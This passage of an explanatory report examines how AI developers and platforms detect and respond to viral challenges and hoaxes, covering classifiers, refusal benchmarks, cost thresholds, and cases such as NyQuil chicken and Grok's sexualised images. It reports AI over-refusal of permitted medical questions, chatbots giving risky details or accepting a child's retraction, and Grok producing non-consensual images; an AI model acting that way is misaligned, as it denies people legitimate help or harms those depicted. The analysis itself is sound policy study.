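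This arrangement can miss a new danger because the small classifier learned from older examples. It may not select a post about the marigold challenge, and then the larger model never applies the new rule to that post. If the small classifier selected 60% of such posts and the larger model correctly judged 90% of those, the system would catch 54%. Better wording of the rule could raise that to 60% at most. A developer who adds a rule for a new trend should also check that the relevant posts reach the larger model, perhaps by temporarily sending it every post that contains the trend's name.

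### Training on fewer examples

A few hundred examples may be enough to train a classifier. Liu and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely. On three moderation tasks, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to copy tens of thousands of labelled answers.

On one task, 61 examples worked as well as the full set of 677. The researchers chose examples on which the untrained model gave different answers when they asked it repeatedly. These were probably the most useful because the model was neither reliably right nor reliably wrong about them. But the researchers needed the larger set to find them, and a two-day-old viral challenge may not have 677 posts.

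Even so, the method could remove much of the delay in Meta's labelling process. The few hundred examples that policy staff label at the start might be enough to train a useful classifier, so Meta would not have to wait months for thousands more.

When training rewarded only the correct final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became nearly empty. Models that were first trained on written examples still produced well-organised explanations, but the reasons were often invented to fit the label. Liu and colleagues reduced these problems by also rewarding explanations of a suitable length and checking the reasoning against a list of criteria. On one task, the full set of rewards raised a model's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61.

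A company can combine reinforcement learning with policy-as-prompt to train a model to follow rules carefully and still change the rules later. Meta's models also received the policy in the prompt, and OpenAI used a form of reinforcement learning to train Safety Reasoner to apply policies. However, Liu and colleagues tested fixed tasks, so their results do not show how well a model trained on one policy would follow a revised version. The SingGuard results suggest that developers should test this.

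### When the underlying model changes

Some classifiers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model produces internally to represent texts. The classifier learns which embeddings tend to belong to harmful texts. If the company later updates that other model, the same text may get a different embedding, and the classifier may no longer classify the text correctly.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then altered the embeddings without retraining the classifiers. The classifiers' ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

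The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8. A company that watched only confidence scores could easily miss the failure. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers after every model update and checking them on newly labelled examples.

But the researchers simulated the updates by adding noise to the embeddings and rotating them instead of comparing two real versions of a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise may also have been much larger than they suggest. They describe a change of about one degree in the embedding's direction, but their formula adds a little random noise to each of its 896 numbers, and together these additions would turn it by about 30 degrees. The study is good evidence that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but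 weak evidence that a small update would cause this.

CaseLaw could have a similar problem, since its library also stores embeddings. If Xiaohongshu replaced the model that produces them, staff would have to reprocess all 40,000 cases and probably reset the similarity thresholds. A policy written in ordinary words is easier to move to a new model, although the new model may interpret some words differently.

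Keeping the old model avoids the sudden change but also keeps its outdated knowledge. Before switching, a developer can run the same validation set on both models. If the new model starts labelling news reports about the marigold challenge as dares, the developer will see it in the results, even if the model is highly confident in those labels.

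## What does it cost to react too much or too little?

A developer can write a rule about the marigold challenge in an afternoon, but deciding whether to use it is harder. A public warning can spread a hoax, but without one, children may learn of a real danger only by getting hurt. The FDA, which had warned about the Benadryl challenge two years earlier, faced this choice in September 2022 over a joke about cooking chicken in NyQuil.

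### NyQuil chicken

In 2017 Tristan Depew posted a picture on Twitter of chicken cooking in NyQuil, an American cold medicine sold without a prescription. He meant it as a joke and didn't intend anyone to eat it, according to MPR News' *Please don't cook chicken in NyQuil, the FDA asks TikTok users*. Snopes' *The ‘NyQuil Chicken Challenge’ Prompted an FDA Warning* reports that the joke appeared on a Reddit forum for disgusting food in 2019 and in a 2020 video whose maker turned the meat with a hair straightener. Some news outlets noticed it in January 2022.

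In a notice dated 15 September 2022, the FDA described a "recent social media video challenge" and acknowledged that it sounded "silly and unappetizing". It warned that heating the medicine could concentrate it and that even the vapour could be harmful. The agency told Fox News that it had spotted the trend through routine drug safety monitoring and wanted to inform parents and health professionals. The notice did not mention anyone who had tried the challenge.

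TikTok told journalists that searches for NyQuil chicken rose from fewer than five on 14 September to about 7,000 by 21 September, and that the challenge was not trending on its platform. NY1 reported that TikTok had blocked results for the name by the morning of the 21st, though people who misspelt it could still find videos, mostly of users reacting in disbelief or mocking the idea.

Techdirt's *FDA Streisands NyQuil Chicken Into Being A Thing* (2022) blames the FDA and the press for the increase. The headline refers to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

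#### What the search figures leave out

The figures count searches, so they do not show how many people cooked the chicken, ate it or fell ill before or after the notice. Snopes found no evidence that more than a few people had taken part.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. Searches rose 1,400-fold, from five to 7,000, but if there had been 500 searches on 14 September, the same number of extra searches would have been a 15-fold rise. Seven thousand searches is also a small number for an app as large as TikTok.

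The figures also don't show what would have happened without the warning. Truth or Fiction's *NyQuil chicken challenge explained* found that a tweet containing the old video went viral on 15 September, the date on the FDA's notice, and that Google searches had peaked higher in January, months before the agency said anything. So the joke could attract attention without the FDA's warning. But most of the September coverage cited the agency and began on the 20th, so the notice probably caused much of the rise. Daily figures would help settle this, since a jump on the 16th would point to the tweet and a jump on the 20th to the news.

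The warning may also have done some good, because it advised parents to lock medicines away, which protects children from many other accidents too. The FDA could have given this advice without describing the chicken, but fewer newspapers would have printed it. Depew thought the agency had acted too late, more than five years after his tweet, and worried that children on TikTok might take the joke less cautiously than his older audience had.

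### The costs of reacting too much

Of the harms of reacting too much, the NyQuil case best illustrates publicity. TikTok's help page *Online challenges* advises users not to pass warnings on, because videos warning about a challenge often make it more popular or accidentally explain how to do it. Safer Schools, a British safeguarding service, similarly suggests that schools acting on the principle of "better safe than sorry" can increase the overall risk if they respond in the wrong way.

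Warnings also frighten people. In TikTok's survey, about one in five teenagers who had come across a self-harm hoax said it had affected their mental health. Evans reports that this group made up 63% of those who said such a hoax had affected them badly.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, warns that people may stop trusting or using a safeguard after repeated false alarms. A girl whose assistant has warned her about three dangers that turned out to be hoaxes may ignore its advice about a hot gel toy. The review adds that teachers and other frontline adults often have to check alerts from systems they did not choose, without enough staff to do it.

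Rules can also stay in place after the trend that prompted them ends. A block on the words "marigold challenge" would keep inconveniencing gardeners long after children had lost interest. Each refusal would be a small nuisance, so gardeners might never complain enough for anyone to remove the rule.

Over-refusal affects people who are trying to help as well as those who need help. A teacher may ask about a challenge because her pupils are talking about it, and a nurse may ask because he is treating a burn. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people read chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as abuse, bullying and hunger. Some thought a refusal could itself do harm, because a child who already feels alone may conclude that there is no point in asking anyone. The researchers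 chose replies that differed from each other, so the study does not show how often chatbots refuse.

#### How often models refuse harmless requests

In recent tests, the rate at which models refuse harmless questions ranges from almost never to almost always, depending on the questions. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on health questions that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. On the hardest thousand, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 49.7% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

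These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers put a question in the hardest group only if at least ten models had refused it. Some of the questions may also not be entirely harmless. An AI model wrote them by rewording harmful requests, and the researchers kept a question if at least four of seven safety filters passed it.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions are much rarer. *HealMed* (2026) asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them (about two in 3,600) and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu, so a low average can hide a higher refusal rate for some users.

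*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 20 models refused none of 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests written as if by a clinician. Claude Fable 5 refused three. The study counted only empty responses that the provider had marked as refusals, so it may have missed refusals that models put into words.

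Fable 5 did far worse on biology. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that it refused 17.4% of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of questions about diagnosing rare diseases. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in either set. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a weaker model is supposed to answer, but the researchers saw no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded. A doctor using an app that connected to Fable the way the researchers did might have received no answer.

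Anthropic had expected many false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, two months after launch, the company retrained the classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests before that change.

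None of these studies covered viral challenges, but their results suggest that over-refusal is now mainly a problem for questions that resemble what safeguards are meant to stop, such as a parent's question about a dangerous stunt.

#### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. The table gives results for four of them on one set of tests.

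| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a strong link between how safe models were and how often they refused harmless requests.

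Whatever the general tendency, Qwen's results show that a model can have low rates of both errors. These models are small and old, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones should do worse. A developer who only makes an existing filter stricter should still expect more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a stricter cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

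### The costs of reacting too little

The most serious consequence is injury. Children have burned themselves on heated NeeDoh toys, for example. An assistant can contribute by giving instructions, or by helping with a request without noticing what is wrong with it. In one of Cha and colleagues' examples, a 14-year-old asked a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and it suggested some. In others, chatbots gave factual details that a young person in distress could have used to hurt themselves.

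One practitioner found such replies hard to judge because a young person could easily find the same facts on Google. That easy access reduces the harm an assistant adds, but doesn't remove it. An assistant may give a direct answer, rather than a search engine's list of pages, to somebody who has just explained why they want it.

False reassurance is harder to notice because the reply sounds kind. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, sent six chatbots five invented messages in which a child hinted at trouble or at harm by another person. In one message, the child mentioned violence and then took it back, and three chatbots accepted the retraction. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

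The study is small and concerns abuse, but something similar could happen with a viral challenge. A girl might write that she burned her hand on a toy, then add that it was nothing. An assistant that had classified the marigold challenge as a hoax might tell her not to worry when it should ask about the burn.

### TikTok's removal of alarmist warnings

In November 2021, Evans announced that TikTok, which already removed hoaxes about suicide and self-harm, would also remove "alarmist warnings" about them. She reasoned that such warnings treat the hoax as real and can distress teenagers even if the person sharing them means well. Posts that calmed people down or gave accurate information could stay, and users who searched for such a hoax would see links to support.

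A month later, TikTok applied the same idea to rumours of violence at American schools. *Tiktok removes school violence challenge warnings* (2021) reports that the company began removing alarmist warnings as misinformation, citing the authorities' conclusion that there was no credible threat.

There is a good case for the policy, because the Momo story spread almost entirely through warnings. A platform that removed only posts by people pretending to be Momo would have left up most of the posts that spread the scare.

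But if TikTok mistakes a real danger for a hoax, the policy removes true warnings, perhaps in the first days when there are few other warnings. TikTok also has a commercial interest in having fewer posts that make its app look dangerous. It could reduce this concern by asking an outside body to confirm that a story is false, as it did in December 2021 when it relied on the authorities.

Another objection is that removing warnings may leave teenagers with only the rumour. Momo also spread through newspapers, schools and Facebook, which TikTok does not control. In TikTok's survey, 56% of parents said they would not mention a self-harm hoax unless their teenager brought it up, while 46% of teenagers wanted good information about risks more widely. If parents stay silent and TikTok removes the warnings, a frightened child may find it harder to learn that the story is false. That risk depends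 largely on whether TikTok replaces what it removes with a clear correction.

A hoax can also carry a real threat. In September 2026, ABC News' *What parents should know about the 'Cat in the Hat'* (2026) reported that American police and schools were warning families about a social media trend after a teenager's arrest in Colorado. The White Hatter's *The “Cat in the Hat” Hoax* (2026) describes the figure in the posts as an AI-generated fake, but adds that a TikTok post included a Canadian boy's name, city and school along with threatening language. Miller's *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools* (2026) reports several arrests of young people. A filter that removed every warning about the Cat as alarmist could have removed one that alerted a school to a specific threat.

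Zoe Hilton, who wrote the report behind TikTok's decision, says on Hwb that journalists play a "critical" role in reporting on children's safety. She recommends finding ways to do this without adding to the harm.

The policy is easiest to defend in its original form, for self-harm hoaxes that specialists have already investigated. In those cases fear causes most of the harm, and there is no physical stunt for a warning to prevent. The case for the policy is much weaker when a story is two days old and nobody has checked it. Evans announced the policy before anyone could measure its effects, so it is not known whether it has made teenagers better off.

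### From an alarm to a probability

A company that hears about the marigold challenge needs a rough idea of how likely it is to be real, meaning that children are actually doing it. The calculation below uses invented numbers, since nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and a sudden rise in posts accompanies 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are real and 900 are false, so the company will see a rise in posts for 80 real alarms and 180 false ones. If it sees a rise, the probability that the alarm is real is 80 ÷ (80 + 180), or about 31%.

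Now suppose hospitals also report a rise in matching injuries. This is a stronger signal because injuries seldom rise by coincidence. Assume they rise for 60% of real trends and 2% of false ones. Of the 80 real trends with a rise in posts, 48 will also have a rise in injuries, compared with 3.6 of the 180 false ones. The probability that the trend is real is now 48 ÷ 51.6, or about 93%.

The injury signal changes the answer so much because it is 30 times as common among real trends as among false ones, while the rise in posts is only four times as common. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by four and then by 30 gives odds of 120 to 9, or the same 93% probability.

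This works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false trend with many posts is no more likely than any other false trend to show a rise in injuries. But a viral rumour might lead doctors to ask about the challenge and record ordinary burns as part of it. If that raised the false-signal rate from 2% to 10% among the 180 false trends, the probability would be about 73% instead of 93%.

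The result also depends on the base rate, as the table shows.

| Share of alarms that are real | After a rise in posts | After a rise in injuries as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 55% |
| 10% | 31% | 93% |
| 30% | 63% | 98% |

A company that is unsure of the base rate should therefore be much less confident after one weak signal than after two good ones. But with these numbers, only 48 of the 100 real trends ever produce both signals, so a company that always waited for both would miss more than half of them. The injury signal also arrives only after somebody has been hurt.

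### How likely is likely enough?

The probability at which a company should act depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The danger is real with probability *p*. If the company acts and the story is false, acting causes harm C_false. If the company does nothing and the danger is real, it fails to prevent harm C_miss.

The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_miss. Acting is better when

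*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a real danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act when the chance that the story is true is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, even if the story is probably false.

C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a burn is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but a warning prevents only one burn in three. The ratio falls from nine to three, and the threshold rises to 25%. People who argue for a warning because an injury would be terrible often leave out this step.

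#### Why a quiet limit can come first

Responses have different drawbacks, so a company can require more evidence for some than for others. An unannounced limit would stop an assistant from explaining how to heat a sealed toy, while still letting it give safety advice to anyone who asked. Hardly anyone has a good reason to want those instructions, and the limit doesn't publicize the story. A public warning reaches far more people but does far more harm if the story is false.

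The next table gives each response invented costs, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if the story is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold instructions for the act | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Show a notice to people who search for the name | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Warn the public by name | 100 | 100 | 50% |

After a rise in posts, the probability is 31%. On average, the quiet limit would prevent about 14 units of harm and cause about 3.5, so it is worthwhile. The public warning would prevent about 31 units but cause about 69, so it is not. After hospitals also report injuries, the probability is 93% and the warning is worthwhile too, even if the quiet limit has already prevented some of the same harm.

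An assistant has even more reason to quietly withhold instructions from a child when the act is plainly dangerous, such as heating a sealed toy. This is true even if the trend is certainly a hoax. The probability that the trend is real matters mainly for what the assistant says about whether other children are doing it, and for whether anyone should warn people who have not asked.

### Graded responses

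*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) argues that a choice between refusing and answering in full is too crude for requests that could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Another option, which researchers call "safe completion", is to give as much useful help as possible without enabling harm. A teacher who asked about the marigold challenge could learn that it involves heating a toy, why that is dangerous and how to treat a burn, without getting instructions for the stunt.

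Fable's biology safeguards are graded in another way, because a blocked question goes to a weaker model. Anthropic also started with a very broad block and narrowed it later. The company judged C_miss so large that even a tiny probability of misuse justified blocking a question. A challenge that might badly burn a child is serious, but it does not threaten thousands of people at once, so there is much less reason to block every question that mentions a toy.

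TikTok's search notice for NyQuil chicken is a good example of a middle step. It read in part, "Some online challenges can be dangerous, disturbing, or even fabricated." That is true of both real challenges and hoaxes, so TikTok could show it before knowing which kind it was dealing with. It also reached only people who had already heard the name. But it gave no information about the chicken itself, so a worried parent would have had to look elsewhere.

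A company could also alert schools or doctors privately before warning the public. But the list of supposed challenges that included "slap a teacher" went from a private group for principals to a public page within a day, so anyone who sends a private alert should word it as if parents will read it.

#### Expiry dates

A temporary rule should lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. The developer who added the name "marigold challenge" on 20 November might set it to expire on 20 December and ask a staff member to review the evidence before then.

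Suppose the rise in posts had brought the probability that the trend is real to 31%, but a month later hospitals have reported no increase in injuries. At the rates used above, the same would happen with 32 of the 80 real trends and about 176 of the 180 false ones, so the probability is now about 15%. That is below the 25% threshold for the search notice, so the notice should be removed, but it is still above the 10% threshold for withholding instructions.

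A lack of injuries may mean that the company's response worked, in which case removing it could let the danger return. Old challenges also come back, as the Benadryl warnings of 2020 and 2026 show. It is better to store an expired rule with its evidence than to delete it, so that staff can restore it in minutes. The general rule about heating sealed toys needs no expiry date, because only the name and any claim about how many children are taking part will go out of date.

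### Whether the costs fit on one scale

The formula works only if a child's burn and a false alarm can be measured in the same units, and many people would object to comparing them this way. A false alarm might frighten 10,000 children for one night, and there is no accepted way to decide whether that is better or worse than one serious burn. Some would say that no amount of mild worry can outweigh a death.

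Reacting too much also harms different people than reacting too little. Egal and Taskin discuss a classifier that looks for signs of abuse in what children tell chatbots. Because children often complain about their parents, a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks, and the resulting investigations would most harm families whom child protection services already serve badly. They conclude that a "more sensitive classifier is not automatically a safer one." A single total of benefits and harms would hide the fact that the people investigated are a different group from those protected.

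This is a good reason to distrust a single total, but any threshold a company uses for acting still implies a comparison between misses and false alarms. If it acts whenever the probability reaches 10%, it is implicitly treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The company can often decide without an exact ratio. At a probability of 31%, acting makes sense if a miss is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. People who disagree about whether the ratio is five or 50 can still agree to act. If they disagree about whether it is one or five, they need either better evidence about the challenge or a response that does less harm if the alarm is false.

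Some limits may work better as fixed rules than as part of the calculation. A company could decide never to give a child instructions for a potentially fatal stunt, and never to name a self-harm hoax to people who have not asked about it. It could also report its false alarms separately for parents, teachers, clinicians and children, so that a low average does not hide a high rate for one group. The staff who choose the thresholds are unlikely to be injured, frightened or refused an answer because of them, which is a reason to publish the thresholds and let the people affected challenge them.

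## Who has had to act, and how fast did they?

A company can choose a sensible threshold for acting and still act too late. Two trends, one from autumn 2025 and one from the following winter, are documented with enough dates to measure the delays. In both, people used an AI image tool to cause the harm, so the tool's maker could change the tool as well as what it told people about the trend.

### The AI homeless man prank

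Teenagers and young adults sent their parents AI-generated pictures of a dishevelled stranger on the family sofa or in a bed, often claiming he had asked to come in. They then posted the parents' panicked replies. Know Your Meme's *AI Homeless Man Prank* (2025) dates one of the earliest known videos to 25 September and the first viral one to the next day. By 2 October, the five TikTok videos it describes had about 17.5 million views combined. The pranksters seem to have started with a Snapchat feature for paying subscribers and later used Google's Gemini.

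On 3 October the Irish police, the Gardaí, asked the public not to take part in the prank. According to RTÉ, officers had already rushed to several reported burglaries that turned out to be pranks. The warning came eight days after the earliest known video.

Other police forces followed within days. Police in Round Rock, Texas, received two emergency calls in early October, according to Police1's *AI homeless man prank*. A parent in Poole, England, rang 999 after receiving pictures from a daughter, and the BBC covered the police warning on 8 October. In *Police warn against pranking people with AI images of homeless intruder*, Young counted warnings from police in at least four American states. One officer told her that armed police might confront an unsuspecting resident. Fox News reports that two young people in Ohio faced criminal charges, and the AI Incident Database lists a report of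 dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands.

It is hard to tell how many people played the prank. Police1 reports more than 19.7 million posts for a TikTok search phrase, but Gizmodo's *Police Say People Keep Calling 911* found about 1,200 videos under the main hashtag. Some pranksters will have used other hashtags or none, but that cannot explain a more than 16,000-fold difference. The larger figure may be a count of something else, such as views.

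The police had better evidence than they had for Momo, because many of them, though not all, were describing calls they had answered. Gizmodo points out that the police in Salem, Massachusetts, did not say whether they had responded to any such call.

The companies did less. TikTok did not comment on the prank to Young, but has said it requires people to label AI-generated content. Snapchat did not reply to Gizmodo. None of these reports mentions a company changing its image tool.

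TikTok's label would not have helped much, because it appears on the video that strangers watch afterwards, while the frightened parent gets the picture in a private message. A visible mark on the image would reach the parent, unless the sender cropped it out. An image tool would also struggle to recognise the prank, since adding a man to a photograph of a sofa is usually harmless, and the harm here comes from the message the teenager then types in another app.

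### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and children. Grok had an account on X, so it could both make the images and publish them there.

The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. That category could include legal images, such as a swimsuit picture an adult requested of herself. Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Even a much lower number would be grave, but "at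 least" is too firm because the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the figure from a sample.

In its first public answer, at the start of January, X put the responsibility on users, according to Cress and McMahon's (2026) *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself, a deadline X met. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Malaysia's national restriction on Grok took effect the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*.

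By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes reports from the same morning that Grok could still produce pictures of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium. The new limits reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the assistant inside X.

Three weeks had passed since the first day of the AI Forensics sample. By comparison, OpenAI had begun withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within about three days. X may have had harder technical work to do, but the danger was already known, so a later knowledge cutoff would have made no difference. Sharing such images was already a crime in Britain, and Ofcom had fined a website that used AI to undress people, for lacking robust age checks.

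#### After the first three weeks

The official response then slowed, although Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information within a week of opening its investigation. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that Ofcom announced its own tests of X and Grok in February, using accounts it controlled. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the January limits were circulating openly.

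On 14 October Ofcom published some of what it had learned. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Grok had still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user said the person had not consented. Ofcom had also found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age, a problem X then fixed. Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. After nine months of investigating, it had not yet ruled.

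The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. She argues that X should have foreseen the problem. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

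| | AI homeless man prank | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date in the evidence | 25 September 2025 | 25 December 2025 |
| Early official response | Irish police warning, 8 days later | Ofcom contacts X, 11 days later |
| Company response | TikTok refers to its labelling rule | X announces limits, 21 days later |
| Formal outcome | Charges against two young people in Ohio | No Ofcom ruling by mid-October 2026 |

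The starting dates are approximate, because somebody may have played the prank or misused Grok earlier, and two notorious cases can't show how quickly authorities usually act. In both cases, though, officials spoke publicly in under two weeks. Police can publish a warning without a ruling, but a regulator must gather evidence and let a company respond before fining it. Ofcom defends the delay by saying that its decisions have to stand up to challenge.

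### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI added viral challenges to its rules for teenagers in several steps. On 29 September 2025, while the homeless man prank was spreading, it launched parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that a teenager's account will show less of several kinds of content, including "viral challenges", once it is linked to a parent's. Only the parent can switch this protection off.

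In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The four commitments are to put teenagers' safety first, encourage real-world support, treat teenagers like teenagers, and be transparent about how the system should behave.

OpenAI followed with age prediction on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is used and the user's stated age. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections, so they no longer depend on a parent linking accounts. An adult placed under these protections by mistake can prove their age with a selfie.

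OpenAI also narrowed its wording. The September announcement covered viral challenges in general, while *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) covers "viral challenges that could encourage risky or harmful behavior in minors". The narrower version is better because a filter that took the earlier one literally would have restricted the ice bucket challenge.

OpenAI published its teen policy pack for other developers in March, and on 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists "dangerous activities" among the higher-risk areas it protects against but does not mention challenges by name. The broader category could be an improvement, since it includes heating a sealed toy whether or not that is a trend.

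#### What the rules leave open

OpenAI says on its current help page, *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT "may respond more cautiously" to risky viral challenges, but the company does not guarantee that every answer will be suitable. When a parent changes the setting, the change may apply only to new conversations.

None of these documents explains how OpenAI learns of a new challenge, who decides that it is risky or how long that takes. They also don't distinguish a real challenge from a hoax. "More cautiously" could mean giving safety advice without instructions, or declining to discuss the subject.

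OpenAI is much more specific about self-harm. If its systems detect signs of it, a small team of trained people reviews the case and may alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepts that this will cause some false alarms, which it considers better than silence. But the system looks for signs that an individual child is in distress, so it would not flag a girl cheerfully asking how long to heat her gel toy.

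Outsiders have little evidence with which to check the rules on dangerous challenges. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models treat users under 18, covering self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. It doesn't list dangerous challenges, though the list may be incomplete. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes a November 2025 evaluation in which the Family Online Safety Institute posed as a teenager and found exposure to risky content and delays before settings took effect. That evaluation tested the earlier parental controls, so it can't show how well the August version works.

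#### Anthropic, Google and Meta

YouTube, which Google owns, bans extremely dangerous challenges and pranks that make people fear immediate physical danger. Meta restricts posts that promote high-risk viral challenges on Facebook and Instagram. These rules cover what people post. A chatbot's answers raise different problems because it has to reply at once and there are no other viewers to report a mistake. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app cover dangerous activities in general terms.

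Anthropic has required users of its own Claude app to be adults, so it has had less need for separate rules for teenagers. The requirement does not keep every child out, and parents and teachers also need good answers about viral challenges.

### British law on stunts and challenges

If children are likely to use a social network or search engine, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the service to protect them from certain kinds of content. One is content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for a challenge or stunt that is highly likely to cause serious injury. Another is content that encourages people to take harmful substances.

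This definition depends on the act, whatever its name or popularity, so Parliament does not have to amend it when a new challenge appears. A developer might write a classifier's rule about sealed toys in the same way. The definition also leaves out most hoaxes and warnings. A school's letter about the marigold challenge doesn't encourage the stunt or explain how to do it, so a platform would have no duty under this item to remove the letter, even if the story were false.

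The Act's threshold is high, though. A dare that occasionally causes a minor burn might not be "highly likely" to cause serious injury. Someone at the platform also has to judge that likelihood, possibly before anyone has been hurt.

#### When a risk changes

Platforms must assess the risks their services pose to children and update the assessment before making any significant change to a service. X's addition of image editing to Grok could count as such a change. A new dare changes what users do but leaves the service the same, so this rule does not cover it. Ofcom's codes partly fill the gap by asking large or risky services to track new kinds of harmful content and unusual increases in it, and to report them to senior managers. This resembles the burst detection that platforms already use, but it does not oblige a platform to warn anyone outside the company.

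In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed that some services should prepare a plan for crises, meaning serious threats to public safety that bring a surge of illegal or harmful content, as happened during the riots of summer 2024. A dare that sent a dozen children to hospital probably would not qualify as a crisis.

Ofcom's strongest powers are slow. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explains that even an urgent blocking order takes time because Ofcom has to show that the service is probably breaking the law. That takes nearly as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths suggests that Parliament might let Ofcom order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases.

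By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the 11 were small companies based abroad, and Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay. Big platforms may therefore take the threat of a fine seriously, but the fine would still come long after a two-week trend had ended.

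#### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where users shared Grok's images with each other, but it could not investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images. By then, the government had promised to look at how the law should treat chatbots.

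A boy could ask three assistants how to do the marigold challenge and get the same dangerous instructions from all three.

- The first composes its answer from its training alone. The duties to protect children from harmful content do not apply.
- The second searches several websites first. The law may treat it as a search service, so the duties can apply.
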